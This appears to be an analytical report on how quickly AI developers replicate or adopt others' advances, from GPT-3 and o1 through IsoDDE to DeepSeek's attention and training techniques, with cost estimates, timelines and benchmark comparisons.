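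Roughly 16 of the 23 months between the GPT-3 paper and Meta's copy passed before Meta started work. The project took about 78 days, including 33 for the final training run, and Meta published the result about four months after training ended. Chips and public software improved during those 16 months, but Meta may also have seen little reason to make a copy earlier.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
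| Compute cost of final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total compute cost, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

These costs are Cottier's estimates, and some are very uncertain. His 90% range for GPT-3's total compute cost, for example, is $15 million to $130 million. Most of the fall in cost came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient.

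Another large saving in compute became possible in March 2022, when DeepMind published evidence that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Training a model of this kind takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. By DeepMind's formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens should perform about as well with 1.05 × 10^23 operations, a third as many. A smaller model also takes less engineering skill to train, because the developer doesn't have to spread it over as many chips.

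### What limited the spread of GPT-3

Cottier judged that the biggest obstacle was getting compute, followed by finding engineers who knew how to train very large models. He estimated that compute for a typical project cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. He was 85% confident that every publicly known model like GPT-3 had come from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million, or from a partnership with one.

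The volunteer group EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 and knew how to do it, but couldn't afford enough compute. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model with 20 billion parameters. Two people did most of the work, and the cloud company CoreWeave donated the compute. The final run used about a third as much compute as GPT-3. EleutherAI had most of the necessary engineering skill, which suggests that more compute would have brought its model much closer to GPT-3.

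DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the chips and engineers, but according to Cottier they had not fully appreciated how useful a model as large as GPT-3 would be. Google took about 18 months to finish a better model, PaLM. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier work on scaling, another developer would have made one of the same discoveries about six months later, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. This guess about what would have happened is much weaker evidence than the dates of the actual models.

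Public software helped less experienced developers a great deal. OpenAI had not released the tools it used to train GPT-3 across many chips. Nvidia's engineers worked out efficient ways to do this and published them in April 2021, along with an improved version of their training software, Megatron-LM, so later teams no longer had to rediscover what OpenAI had kept to itself. Meta, EleutherAI, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and the international BigScience project all used the code for their own large models.

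### How much compute missing know-how costs

Money can partly make up for a lack of experience. Cottier put this into a simple formula:

total compute cost = ideal cost × K × D ÷ U

The ideal cost is the price of renting chips for one perfect training run, with the chips running at their full theoretical speed. For GPT-3, this is about $0.82 million at 2022 prices. K is the total compute used, including experiments and failed runs, divided by the compute for the final run. D is the fraction of the rental price that the developer actually pays. U is the fraction of the chips' full speed that the developer achieves. The values below are based on his examples.

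| | Expert team with its own chips | Less experienced team renting chips |
|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 5 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| U | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total compute cost | $1.0 million | $8.6 million |

The less experienced team pays almost nine times as much. Higher chip prices account for about a factor of two, and running the chips less efficiently and making more mistakes account for about a factor of four. Cottier thought that four people with two years of relevant experience between them could replicate GPT-3 with a budget of around $10 million, but that only the top three to seven laboratories could do it with $2 million.

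He chose these values by judgement. EleutherAI did better than his less experienced team, running its chips at 38% of full speed and using only about a third of its compute for preliminary work. But one of its leading members said they had learned a lot from earlier models and had probably been a bit lucky.

The formula also assumes that the team eventually gets everything right. The OpenFold3 team had 256 Nvidia H100 chips for training, DeepMind's prediction code and about $17 million worth of computing. But almost two years after DeepMind published the method, the team's model still fell short on antibody predictions, and the OpenFold Consortium made improving them a major priority for 2026.

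## Reproductions of advances whose method was kept secret

DeepMind and OpenAI described AlphaFold 3 and GPT-3 in enough detail that rivals knew roughly what to build. Since then, developers have more often shown what a new system can do without disclosing the method. The cases with the clearest dates are OpenAI's reasoning models, the drug-design system IsoDDE, and the gold-medal scores that AI systems reached at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Outsiders matched at least part of each result within five months.

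### How a model learns to reason at length

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest version uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with numerical answers or coding tasks with tests.

1. The developer starts with an ordinary language model that can already solve some of the problems.
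2. The model makes several attempts at one problem, each time writing its working first and then a final answer.
3. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. It ignores the working.
4. The training software adjusts the weights so that the text of the better attempts becomes more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.
5. The developer repeats this with thousands of other problems.

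Attempts in which the model checks its arithmetic or tries a second approach are right more often, so training makes those behaviors more common and the answers longer, without anyone having to write examples of good reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran this procedure on its own base model and called the result R1-Zero. During training, the average answer grew from a few hundred tokens to around 10,000, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

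Step 4 requires some way of deciding which attempts were better than expected. The older approach trains a second network, often about as large as the first, to predict how well the model will do. In February 2024 DeepSeek published a cheaper algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares the attempts with each other. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

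Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lowers it in the other six, within limits that stop any one update from changing the model too much. If all eight attempts are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A developer therefore needs a base model that succeeds some of the time.

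### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

In November 2023, Reuters and The Information reported that OpenAI researchers had made an advance, known internally as Q*, with a model that could solve school-level maths problems. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, ten months later. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to think through problems, and published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and more time spent thinking. It did not publish the algorithm or the training data. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

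| Date | Event | Time from o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Press reports of Q* | 10 months before |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO | 7 months before |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek previews a small reasoning model, R1-Lite | 69 days after |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with its weights and recipe | 130 days after |
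| 24 January 2025 | Researchers at Berkeley reproduce R1-Zero's training on a number game | 134 days after |

DeepSeek reported that R1-Lite outscored o1-preview on the AIME, by 52.5% to 44.6%, but trailed it on graduate-level science questions. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December, so it met a strict standard for reproduction on competition mathematics.

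Catching up took 130 days from the release of o1-preview, or 46 days from the release of the full o1. OpenAI's total lead was longer. If the November 2023 press reports about Q* described an early form of the same method, OpenAI had it for at least 14 months before anyone else matched the results. Outsiders still don't know whether Q* was that method or only a step towards it.

Cost did little to slow DeepSeek. The company later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, not counting the base model. A developer that already had a strong base model could afford several failed attempts at reasoning training.

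### Copies of R1

DeepSeek published more than OpenAI had, but not everything. In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) surveyed attempts to rebuild R1 in the months after its release. They note that DeepSeek named its algorithm, GRPO, and said it used rule-based rewards, but withheld the training data and the settings for both main stages of training. It also withheld the 800,000 examples it had used to teach smaller models to reason.

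Many groups took the shortcut of training a smaller model to imitate R1's solutions. They collected maths and coding problems, had R1 solve them, and kept the solutions that passed a check. The results below are for models with 32 billion parameters, all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own small model | 800,000 | 72.6% |
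| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then about 3,000 harder ones | 73.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |

Two of these projects matched DeepSeek's score without its data. Some of the reproductions surveyed may have inflated scores, because training sets can contain test questions. Of the projects Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only Light-R1 and LIMO clearly described removing such questions, and the Light-R1 team found that several public datasets contained questions from MATH500, another popular test.

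The shortcut worked because DeepSeek let everyone read R1's reasoning and train on it. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, so its rivals could not train on it.

Other groups repeated R1's reinforcement learning. Within four days of the recipe's publication, researchers at Berkeley had trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to test combinations and check its own results, and the researchers said that anyone could repeat the experiment for less than $30. They showed that the training method worked on a toy problem, which is a long way from building a general model as good as R1.

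### Why DeepSeek caught up so quickly

After DeepSeek released R1, Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. He had little reason to flatter a competitor, but he was judging from DeepSeek's paper, without access to its internal records.

The GRPO paper partly supports him. It shows that DeepSeek was using reinforcement learning for mathematics seven months before o1-preview. But the gains were small at that stage, with a 7-billion-parameter model improving from 46.8% to 51.7% on a standard maths test. DeepSeek's researchers found that training had made the model more consistent but had not widened the range of problems it could solve when given many attempts. They also relied mostly on a second model to score the answers, whereas R1-Zero used simple rules. So DeepSeek had the algorithm in February 2024, but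 no strong evidence of how well it would work with a better base model and much longer training.

Developers learned from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that reinforcement learning on long written reasoning worked and that it kept working as OpenAI added compute. The announcement included a few complete examples of the hidden reasoning but left out much of the method. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible next steps or that OpenAI had trained a separate model to grade each step. DeepSeek reported trying both ideas without success before it settled on a simpler method for R1. Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, and it also used neither idea. The simpler method can't have been very hard to find once people were looking for it. However, both companies finished their models after o1-preview came out,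 so we can't tell whether either would have found the method without OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI offered another explanation in January 2025, when it told the *Financial Times* it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In exchanges with the referees of a paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but accepted that its base model had probably been trained on AI-written text from the web. OpenAI has not published evidence that would settle the matter. Copying was not necessary to produce this kind of reasoning. Users could not see o1's full reasoning, R1-Zero learned to reason at length only from whether its answers were right or wrong, and the Berkeley group got the same behaviour in a small model without reasoning examples. Outputs from OpenAI's models could still have improved the base model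 or saved DeepSeek some time.

The most likely explanation combines the first two and is that DeepSeek already had most of the parts, and o1-preview gave it a reason to put them together at scale.

### The effect of knowing that a result is possible

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says he heard from a source he considers credible that OpenAI had the advance behind o1 for some time before releasing it. According to this account, OpenAI employees believed that the other leading companies had already worked out something similar, but those companies were well behind, so the release helped competitors much more than OpenAI had expected.

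This account is secondhand and comes from one unnamed person, but the public dates are consistent with it. The press reported on OpenAI's work for ten months, and no rival announced a comparable model in that time. DeepSeek's preview came ten weeks after o1-preview, and Alibaba and Google both showed reasoning models before the end of the year.

A release helps a rival more than rumours do, because published scores show whether an advance is worth a hundred people's time. A research manager can't tell that from hearing that OpenAI is excited about something. The scores also give the rival's engineers a target, so the engineers can tell a promising experiment from a failed one, and they can study the product itself.

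Greenblatt's account also suggests that companies may misjudge how far ahead their secrets put them. OpenAI seems to have been badly wrong about its rivals' progress, even though it had more money and better contacts than almost anyone else trying to follow their work. A company that underestimates its lead may publish a secret it could have kept for longer.

### IsoDDE

Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company in drug discovery, gave outsiders even less to go on. On 10 February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, its closed successor to AlphaFold 3, and published a 27-page technical report on its performance. Isomorphic Labs (2026) claimed large improvements on several tasks:

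- On structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the test cases least like its training data.
- On antibodies attached to their targets, it produced high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3.
- On binding affinity, which is how strongly a molecule sticks to a protein, it did better than slow simulations based on physics.
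- It could find places on a protein where a drug might bind, given only the protein's sequence.

Outside scientists were impressed by Isomorphic's results but had little idea how the company had achieved them. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, OpenFold co-founder Mohammed AlQuraishi called the work a major advance but said "we know nothing of the details". He thought the results on unfamiliar drug molecules suggested something quite novel. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals wondered how much was due to private data from drug companies. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the open Boltz-2 model, doubted that private data was essential, because his team was still getting large gains from public data. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said only that the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts and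 that the improvement came from a mixture of compute, data and algorithms.

Unlike o1, IsoDDE was not on sale to the public. Competitors had the reported scores and the names of the tests, but they couldn't run the system to see where it failed.

### OpenDDE

A group at Aureka AI Research released an open system called OpenDDE. Toolome's *OpenDDE* dates the system's first public appearance to 3 July 2026, 143 days after Isomorphic's announcement. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Hua, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first openly licensed model to reach IsoDDE's accuracy in predicting the structures of complexes.

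The OpenDDE team counted a prediction as a success if it scored above 0.23 on DockQ, a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the predicted contact between two molecules matches the real one. OpenDDE succeeded on 51.0%, 70.0% and 66.4% of cases in three collections of antibody structures. The team assembled the last collection from recently released structures, so it is the one a model is least likely to have memorised. The best earlier open model succeeded on 51.0% of its cases. OpenDDE's success rate on that collection rose to 80.1% when the researchers picked the best of its several attempts by comparing them with the true structure, so in some cases the model produced a successful prediction but ranked a failed one first.

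After five weeks of preparing data, the team trained the model for six weeks on 400 Nvidia chips and a further week on 64 newer ones, using about 414,000 GPU-hours in total. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that compute would cost a little over $800,000. Data preparation and training alone took 12 of the roughly 20 weeks between the two announcements, so the group must have started very soon after seeing IsoDDE's results or already been working on a similar model. OpenDDE's developers also drew heavily on data and methods from the public reproductions of AlphaFold 3, including Protenix and OpenFold3, which had themselves taken many months and millions of dollars.

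The evidence that OpenDDE equals IsoDDE on antibodies is weaker than OpenDDE's announcement suggests. Nobody outside Isomorphic and its partners can run IsoDDE, so the comparison depends on Isomorphic's published figures. Hua and colleagues also plot IsoDDE above their own model in a chart of accuracy against training compute, and say that a gap remains.

An outside test was also less favourable. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, ran four models on FoldBench, one of the same antibody collections. OpenDDE came first, but it succeeded on 59.4% of cases instead of the 70.0% its developers had reported, perhaps because the two groups set up their tests differently. At the stricter DockQ threshold of 0.80, OpenDDE succeeded on 29.4% and AlphaFold 3 on 24.7%, a ratio of about 1.2. Isomorphic had claimed a ratio of 2.3 between its own model and AlphaFold 3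 at that threshold, but on a different and probably harder set of structures and with many more attempts per case. The two ratios therefore aren't directly comparable, but they give some reason to doubt that OpenDDE fully matches Isomorphic's model.

Hua and colleagues don't claim to have matched IsoDDE on drug-like molecules or binding affinity. They concentrated on proteins and antibodies, and in early tests they saw little connection between performance on those and on small molecules. Jang and colleagues found the same weakness in OpenDDE, which placed last of the four models on proteins bound to small molecules, scoring 55.3% against 61.2% for AlphaFold 3 and 64.3% for the best model.

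The team also did not discover Isomorphic's method. They say they can't tell which differences between the two systems matter, whether in design, data, scale or how each generates its answers. Their main change from AlphaFold 3 was to make the central part of the network three times as wide, which takes about nine times as much computation. They also added training objectives that favor surfaces that fit together. Across the few models they compared, antibody accuracy rose fairly steadily with training compute. Some of IsoDDE's advantage on antibodies may therefore have come from scale, in which case rivals could match that part without learning Isomorphic's method.

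### Later attempts on drug molecules and affinity

Another company has since matched IsoDDE's affinity scores. In November 2026, *RUBY* (Genesis Research Team, 2026) reported results on the three public tests that Isomorphic had used. The figures below are correlations between predicted and measured binding strength, where 1 is perfect. The Boltz-2 figures come from its developers, who released it in 2025.

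| Model | OpenFE | CASP16 | FEP+ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltz-2 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| IsoDDE (February 2026) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| RUBY (November 2026) | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The differences between RUBY and IsoDDE are too small to rank them. Isomorphic has published only averages, so Genesis could not check whether RUBY's lead was larger than chance would produce. Genesis took about nine months to reach similar results, building on a structure model it had described in 2025. It trained RUBY partly on private data, so another group couldn't rebuild the whole system from the public part that Genesis released, about 5.4 million measurements.

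Researchers at Stanford question whether this comparison is possible. *STORM* (Pandit, Koodli and colleagues, 2026) leaves IsoDDE out of its tests because Isomorphic has disclosed the cutoff date for its training data but not what the data contains, so a higher score might come from better data rather than a better method. Very different methods can also produce similar scores. The Stanford model uses no three-dimensional structure and averages 15 small networks trained on past measurements, yet it is about as accurate as Boltz-2 on the three tests in the table.

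The tests may also be too easy. Shenoy, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Nesso-1*, found that OpenFE and CASP16 mostly contain chemistry similar to the data on which these models train. Their open model, Nesso-1, did better than Boltz-2 on the public tests, but on a newer test with less familiar chemistry it was only modestly better than ranking molecules by weight. The Genesis team found that Boltz-2 and Nesso-1 did worse on its partner's current drug projects than on the public tests. RUBY held up better on those projects, but nobody has run IsoDDE on them. Two systems with equal public scores could therefore perform very differently on the new molecules that drug companies care about most.

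The clearest remaining gap between open models and Isomorphic's is in predicting the structures of unfamiliar drug molecules, the ability that had most impressed AlQuraishi. In September 2026, Jang and colleagues tested open models on the low-similarity part of Runs N' Poses, the benchmark behind Isomorphic's claim. AlphaFold 3 scored 28.9%. They also combined the internal representations of four models, but the best combination only equalled AlphaFold 3. Seven months earlier, Isomorphic had reported more than double AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases.

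The company has kept its method secret. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding on 17 November, it still described IsoDDE as proprietary and said it was scaling the system up. Jaderberg had said in February that the company also had other versions, trained on different data, for work with its partners. Rivals are trying to match the figures in a report that is now nine months old.

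### Gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students attempt six difficult problems that each require a full written proof. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Both companies said they had used reinforcement learning and long thinking times, but neither published a detailed method.

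On 27 November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, the first open-weight model with a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This was 131 days after OpenAI announced its own gold-medal score. A program can't check a written proof the way it can check a numerical answer, so DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and used its grades as rewards for a second model that wrote them. DeepSeek published this method, but OpenAI's may have been different. The test was also slightly easier by then, because the problems and their solutions had been public for four months.

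### Secrets that left no record

Taken together, the cases suggest that a competitor needs four or five months to match a result whose method is secret.

| Result | First outside match | Time from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, competition mathematics | R1-Lite | 69 days |
| Full o1, competition mathematics | R1 | 130 days from o1-preview |
| Olympiad gold medal | DeepSeekMath-V2 (first open model) | 131 days |
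| IsoDDE, antibodies | OpenDDE (parity uncertain) | 143 days |
| IsoDDE, public affinity tests | RUBY | about 9 months |
| IsoDDE, unfamiliar drug molecules | None among the open models tested in September 2026 | more than 7 months |

This table makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. The times leave out the period of secrecy before each announcement, and a company that finds a better training method and uses it without announcing it doesn't appear in the table.

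Suppose companies make ten secret discoveries. Rivals match four after five months each, and the other six stay secret for three years. Someone who sees only the four matched cases will conclude that secrets last five months, when the true average is almost two years. Researchers can reduce this error by counting unmatched results as still running, as the last row of the table does, but only if they know the results exist.

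Companies also choose which secret advances to announce, and when. If OpenAI released o1 partly because it thought its rivals were close, as Greenblatt's account suggests, then announced advances will include an unusual number that the discoverer expected rivals to match soon anyway. Announced advances also tend to be impressive, so more people try to copy them than would try to copy an obscure improvement to a training procedure.

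When followers delay announcing their own results, as DeepMind did after it overtook GPT-3, the measured lag comes out months too long. This can't make up for the opposite bias from secret advances that nobody has noticed, because those are missing from the record however long they stay secret.

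## How fast other developers took up DeepSeek's efficiency techniques

DeepSeek publishes its main techniques in technical reports and releases its models with code for running them, so secrecy does not explain any delay in other developers' use of these techniques. It took 14 months for another company to release a flagship model with DeepSeek's latent attention, which saves memory, and five months for one with its sparse attention, which saves computation on long texts. Outsiders took only four or five months to match several results whose methods were secret. Uptake can be slower than reproduction because a company must want to use a technique as well as be able to build it.

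### Multi-head latent attention

In each layer of a language model, attention lets every token use information from the tokens before it. For each token, the model computes a key, which determines how much weight later tokens give it, and a value, which is the information they receive. The model does this in many parallel units called heads. While generating text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the chips' memory, so memory use grows with the length of the text.

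With latent attention, the model stores a compressed version of each token's keys and values. It multiplies the token's internal representation by a learned matrix to get a short list of numbers, and later computes the keys and values from that list using other learned matrices. It also stores one small extra key for the token's position.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 61 layers and 128 heads per layer. Each head has a key and a value of 128 numbers each. The compressed list has 512 numbers, and the position key has 64.

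| | Standard attention | Latent attention |
|---|---|---|
| Values stored per token per layer | 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 | 512 + 64 = 576 |
| Memory per token, at 2 bytes a value | 4.0 MB | 70 KB |
| Memory for 128,000 tokens | 512 GB | 9 GB |

Latent attention therefore stores about a 57th as much as standard attention. However, many developers had already moved to grouped-query attention, a 2023 method in which several heads share the same keys and values, so they had much less to gain from latent attention. The Chinese company Zhipu AI compared grouped-query and latent attention in *GLM-5* (2026). The grouped-query version, with eight groups, stored 2,048 values per token per layer, 3.6 times as many as latent attention.

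DeepSeek introduced latent attention with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. The first flagship from another developer to use it was Moonshot's Kimi K2, 14 months later in July 2025. Kimi K2 came only seven months after DeepSeek-V3, which had shown that latent attention worked in a model with 671 billion parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the design as "similar to DeepSeek-V3". According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, the K2 family has the same number of layers as V3 and the same sizes for the compressed list and position key, but half as many attention heads. Zhipu didn't use latent attention in a flagship until GLM-5 in February 2026, 21 months after DeepSeek-V2.

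### Fine-grained experts and low-precision training

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token, so a developer can build a large model without running all of it on every token. In 2024 DeepSeek published a fine-grained version, with many small experts instead of a few large ones, plus a shared expert that processes every token. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the router picks 8 of 256 small experts. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token.

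The first outside use of fine-grained experts is hard to date because there is no agreed size at which experts count as fine-grained. Kimi K2 is a clear case, and it came at most 18 months after DeepSeek's paper. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), Moonshot found in its own tests that adding more experts kept improving the model at a fixed compute budget, so it used 384.

Low-precision training stores numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations. An 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so one unusually large number can leave too little precision for the rest. To address this, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale. It also found that Nvidia's H800 chips added up 8-bit products too roughly, with errors of up to nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the running totals to more precise parts of the chip after every 128 products.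 In tests on two smaller models, the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported the first demonstration of 8-bit training in an extremely large model, though it did not invent the technique. Later uses are harder to date than changes in architecture, because a finished model's weights don't reliably show which number format the developer used during training.

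### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

With full attention, the cost of processing a text grows with the square of its length, L². DeepSeek Sparse Attention reduces this cost by adding a small component called a lightning indexer. For each new token:

1. The indexer scores every earlier token for relevance, using a cheap calculation.
2. The model selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. The main attention calculation uses only those tokens.

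For a text of L tokens, the work in the main attention calculation scales with L × 2,048 instead of L². For the last token of a 131,072-token text, that is 64 times less work. The total reduction is smaller because the indexer still processes every preceding token. Zhipu estimates that the method cuts attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

DeepSeek released its first model with sparse attention, V3.2-Exp, in September 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that the company converted an existing model instead of training a new one. It trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens, then adapted the whole model on 943.7 billion. Zhipu did the same with GLM-5 and found that 20 billion tokens were enough for the second stage, about 2% of what DeepSeek had used. On four long-text tests, Zhipu's converted model beat the original on two, tied on one and did worse on one.

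Zhipu was the fastest to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency techniques. The dates below come from Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a public catalogue of model designs, and from Ding's *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026).

| Developer | Model | Date | Months after V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-5 | February 2026 | 5 |
| MiniMax | M3 (own variant) | June 2026 | 9 |
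| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (own variant) | August 2026 | 11 |
| Tencent | Hy4 preview | August 2026 | 11 |
| Mistral | Trillion-parameter model (modified version) | October 2026 | 13 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 (October in Ding) | 13 to 14 |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.5 Flash | November 2026 | 14 |

### Muon

Muon came from outside the large laboratories. It is an optimizer, a rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of training examples. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers had used another optimizer, AdamW, as the default for nearly a decade.

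AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. The proposed change to that matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the size of the change in each direction. Muon uses approximately UVᵀ instead, so that all directions change by about the same amount and a few can't dominate. In *Muon* (2025), training with Muon reached a given loss with 48–52% of the compute AdamW needed.

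Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon in 2024 as a blog post and a code repository, both cited in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). In February 2025, Moonshot researchers reported using Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MuonAll* (2025), they made Muon work at this scale by adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and adjusting the size of the updates. Moonshot then used Muon for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, with a further fix for unstable training.

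DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW but switched to Muon for DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek set the size of the updates to 0.18, close to the 0.2 that Moonshot had used. DeepSeek adopted Muon 14 months after Moonshot scaled it up, the same time Moonshot had taken to adopt latent attention.

Later refinements of Muon spread too. For GLM-5, Zhipu applied Muon to each attention head separately. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3 five months later, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Moonshot may have learned the technique from Zhipu or worked it out independently.

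### How widely the techniques have spread

By early September 2026, most open-weight models still didn't use DeepSeek's attention methods. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counted the mechanisms in 101 designs, some of which used more than one. Grouped-query attention and its close relatives appeared in 65, DeepSeek's latent attention in 24, and its sparse attention in 6.

Companies often release several models with the same design, so there are fewer adopters than models. Five of the 24 models with latent attention are DeepSeek's own, and the other 19 come from eight other developers. Of the six models with DeepSeek's sparse attention, one is DeepSeek's, four are Zhipu's and one is Tencent's.

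The counts also include models that predate these techniques, such as GPT-2, and small models, which benefit less from the memory savings. The Indian company Sarvam, for example, used grouped-query attention in its 30-billion-parameter model and latent attention in its 105-billion-parameter one. Uptake is therefore higher among recent large models than across all the models counted.

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined code sharing among 164 language-model architectures in Hugging Face's transformers library, a popular collection of model code. Each architecture has three core blocks: attention, a feed-forward network, and the layer that combines them. Of the 48 architectures added in 2025, 39 took at least two of these blocks from another model's code. Across the whole library, the most common sources of the 288 borrowed blocks were Meta's Llama (80), DeepSeek-V3 (13), Qwen3-MoE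 (12) and Mistral (10).

Türkoğlu warns that code reuse differs from design influence. Around 2024, the library began to define new models as edits of old ones, so borrowing would have increased even if the designs had not become more alike. A model that reuses Llama's code for grouped-query attention counts as borrowing from Llama, although Llama's developers didn't invent that method. A developer that learned latent attention from DeepSeek's report but wrote its own code would not add to DeepSeek's count of 13.

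### Doubts about whether a technique works

Technical reports often give other developers little evidence that a new technique helps. Türkoğlu used language models to classify 73 claims of new architecture or training methods in a random sample of 40 reports. Only 19 claims had a controlled comparison, meaning a test with and without the change at the same model size, on the same data and for the same number of tokens. Another 20 had comparisons in which other things also changed, and 34 had no comparison. No human has checked the classifications, so the exact counts are uncertain. But developers have good reason to doubt claims that a new technique helps. Türkoğlu cites an earlier study in which Narang and colleagues tested many proposed changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase and found that most did not help.

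Developers test techniques themselves, usually on small models first. Before settling on DeepSeek's sparse attention, Zhipu tried several other ways of reducing the computation attention needs on a 9-billion-parameter model. In the simplest, every second layer attended only to nearby tokens, and the model's score on a long-text test fell from 75.3 to 44.9. The best alternative still lost 5.7 points. When Zhipu added DeepSeek's method to a different small model, that model's score on the same test fell by only 0.35 points.

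A technique that works for one developer can also work poorly with another's methods. When Zhipu first trained a model with latent attention and Muon, the model scored 48.9 on a reasoning test, compared with 53.3 for one with grouped-query attention. Applying Muon to each attention head separately raised the score to 51.8, which Zhipu considered close enough. This extra work may partly explain why Zhipu took so long to adopt latent attention.

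Other developers may keep only the part of a technique that works for them. Türkoğlu notes that the developers of OLMoE, a 2024 research model, tested the two parts of DeepSeek's expert design separately and found that small experts helped but shared experts did not. Meta's 816-billion-parameter model of October 2026 has 256 experts per layer and no shared expert.

Ding suggests that sparse attention may be holding open-weight models back, and proves that it has a limitation. The proof uses a task in which a model has to combine information from all over a text to work out an address, then look up what is stored there. Two layers of full attention can do this perfectly, but sparse attention does little better than guessing if it has too few layers and selects too few tokens in each.

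But Ding also proves that sparse attention can do the task whenever k^(L−1) exceeds the number of entries in the lookup table, where k is the number of tokens selected and L is the number of layers. With k = 2,048, three layers are more than enough for a million-token text, because k^(L−1) is about 4.2 million, and real models have dozens of layers. The proof therefore gives developers little reason to avoid DeepSeek's version.

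### Planned training runs

Developers can usually change a model's architecture only when they train a new base model. Moonshot kept the same text design from Kimi K2 through K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code, and didn't replace it until K3 in July 2026, a year after K2.

Teams with fixed schedules have even less room to experiment. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers had about 75 days on 1,024 chips. They tried a design in which some layers attend only to nearby tokens, but left it out to keep training stable. They chose the number of attention heads for that model and its successor, described in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), partly on the basis of Moonshot's published experiments. A team that can train only once has good reason to prefer methods that others have already used at scale.

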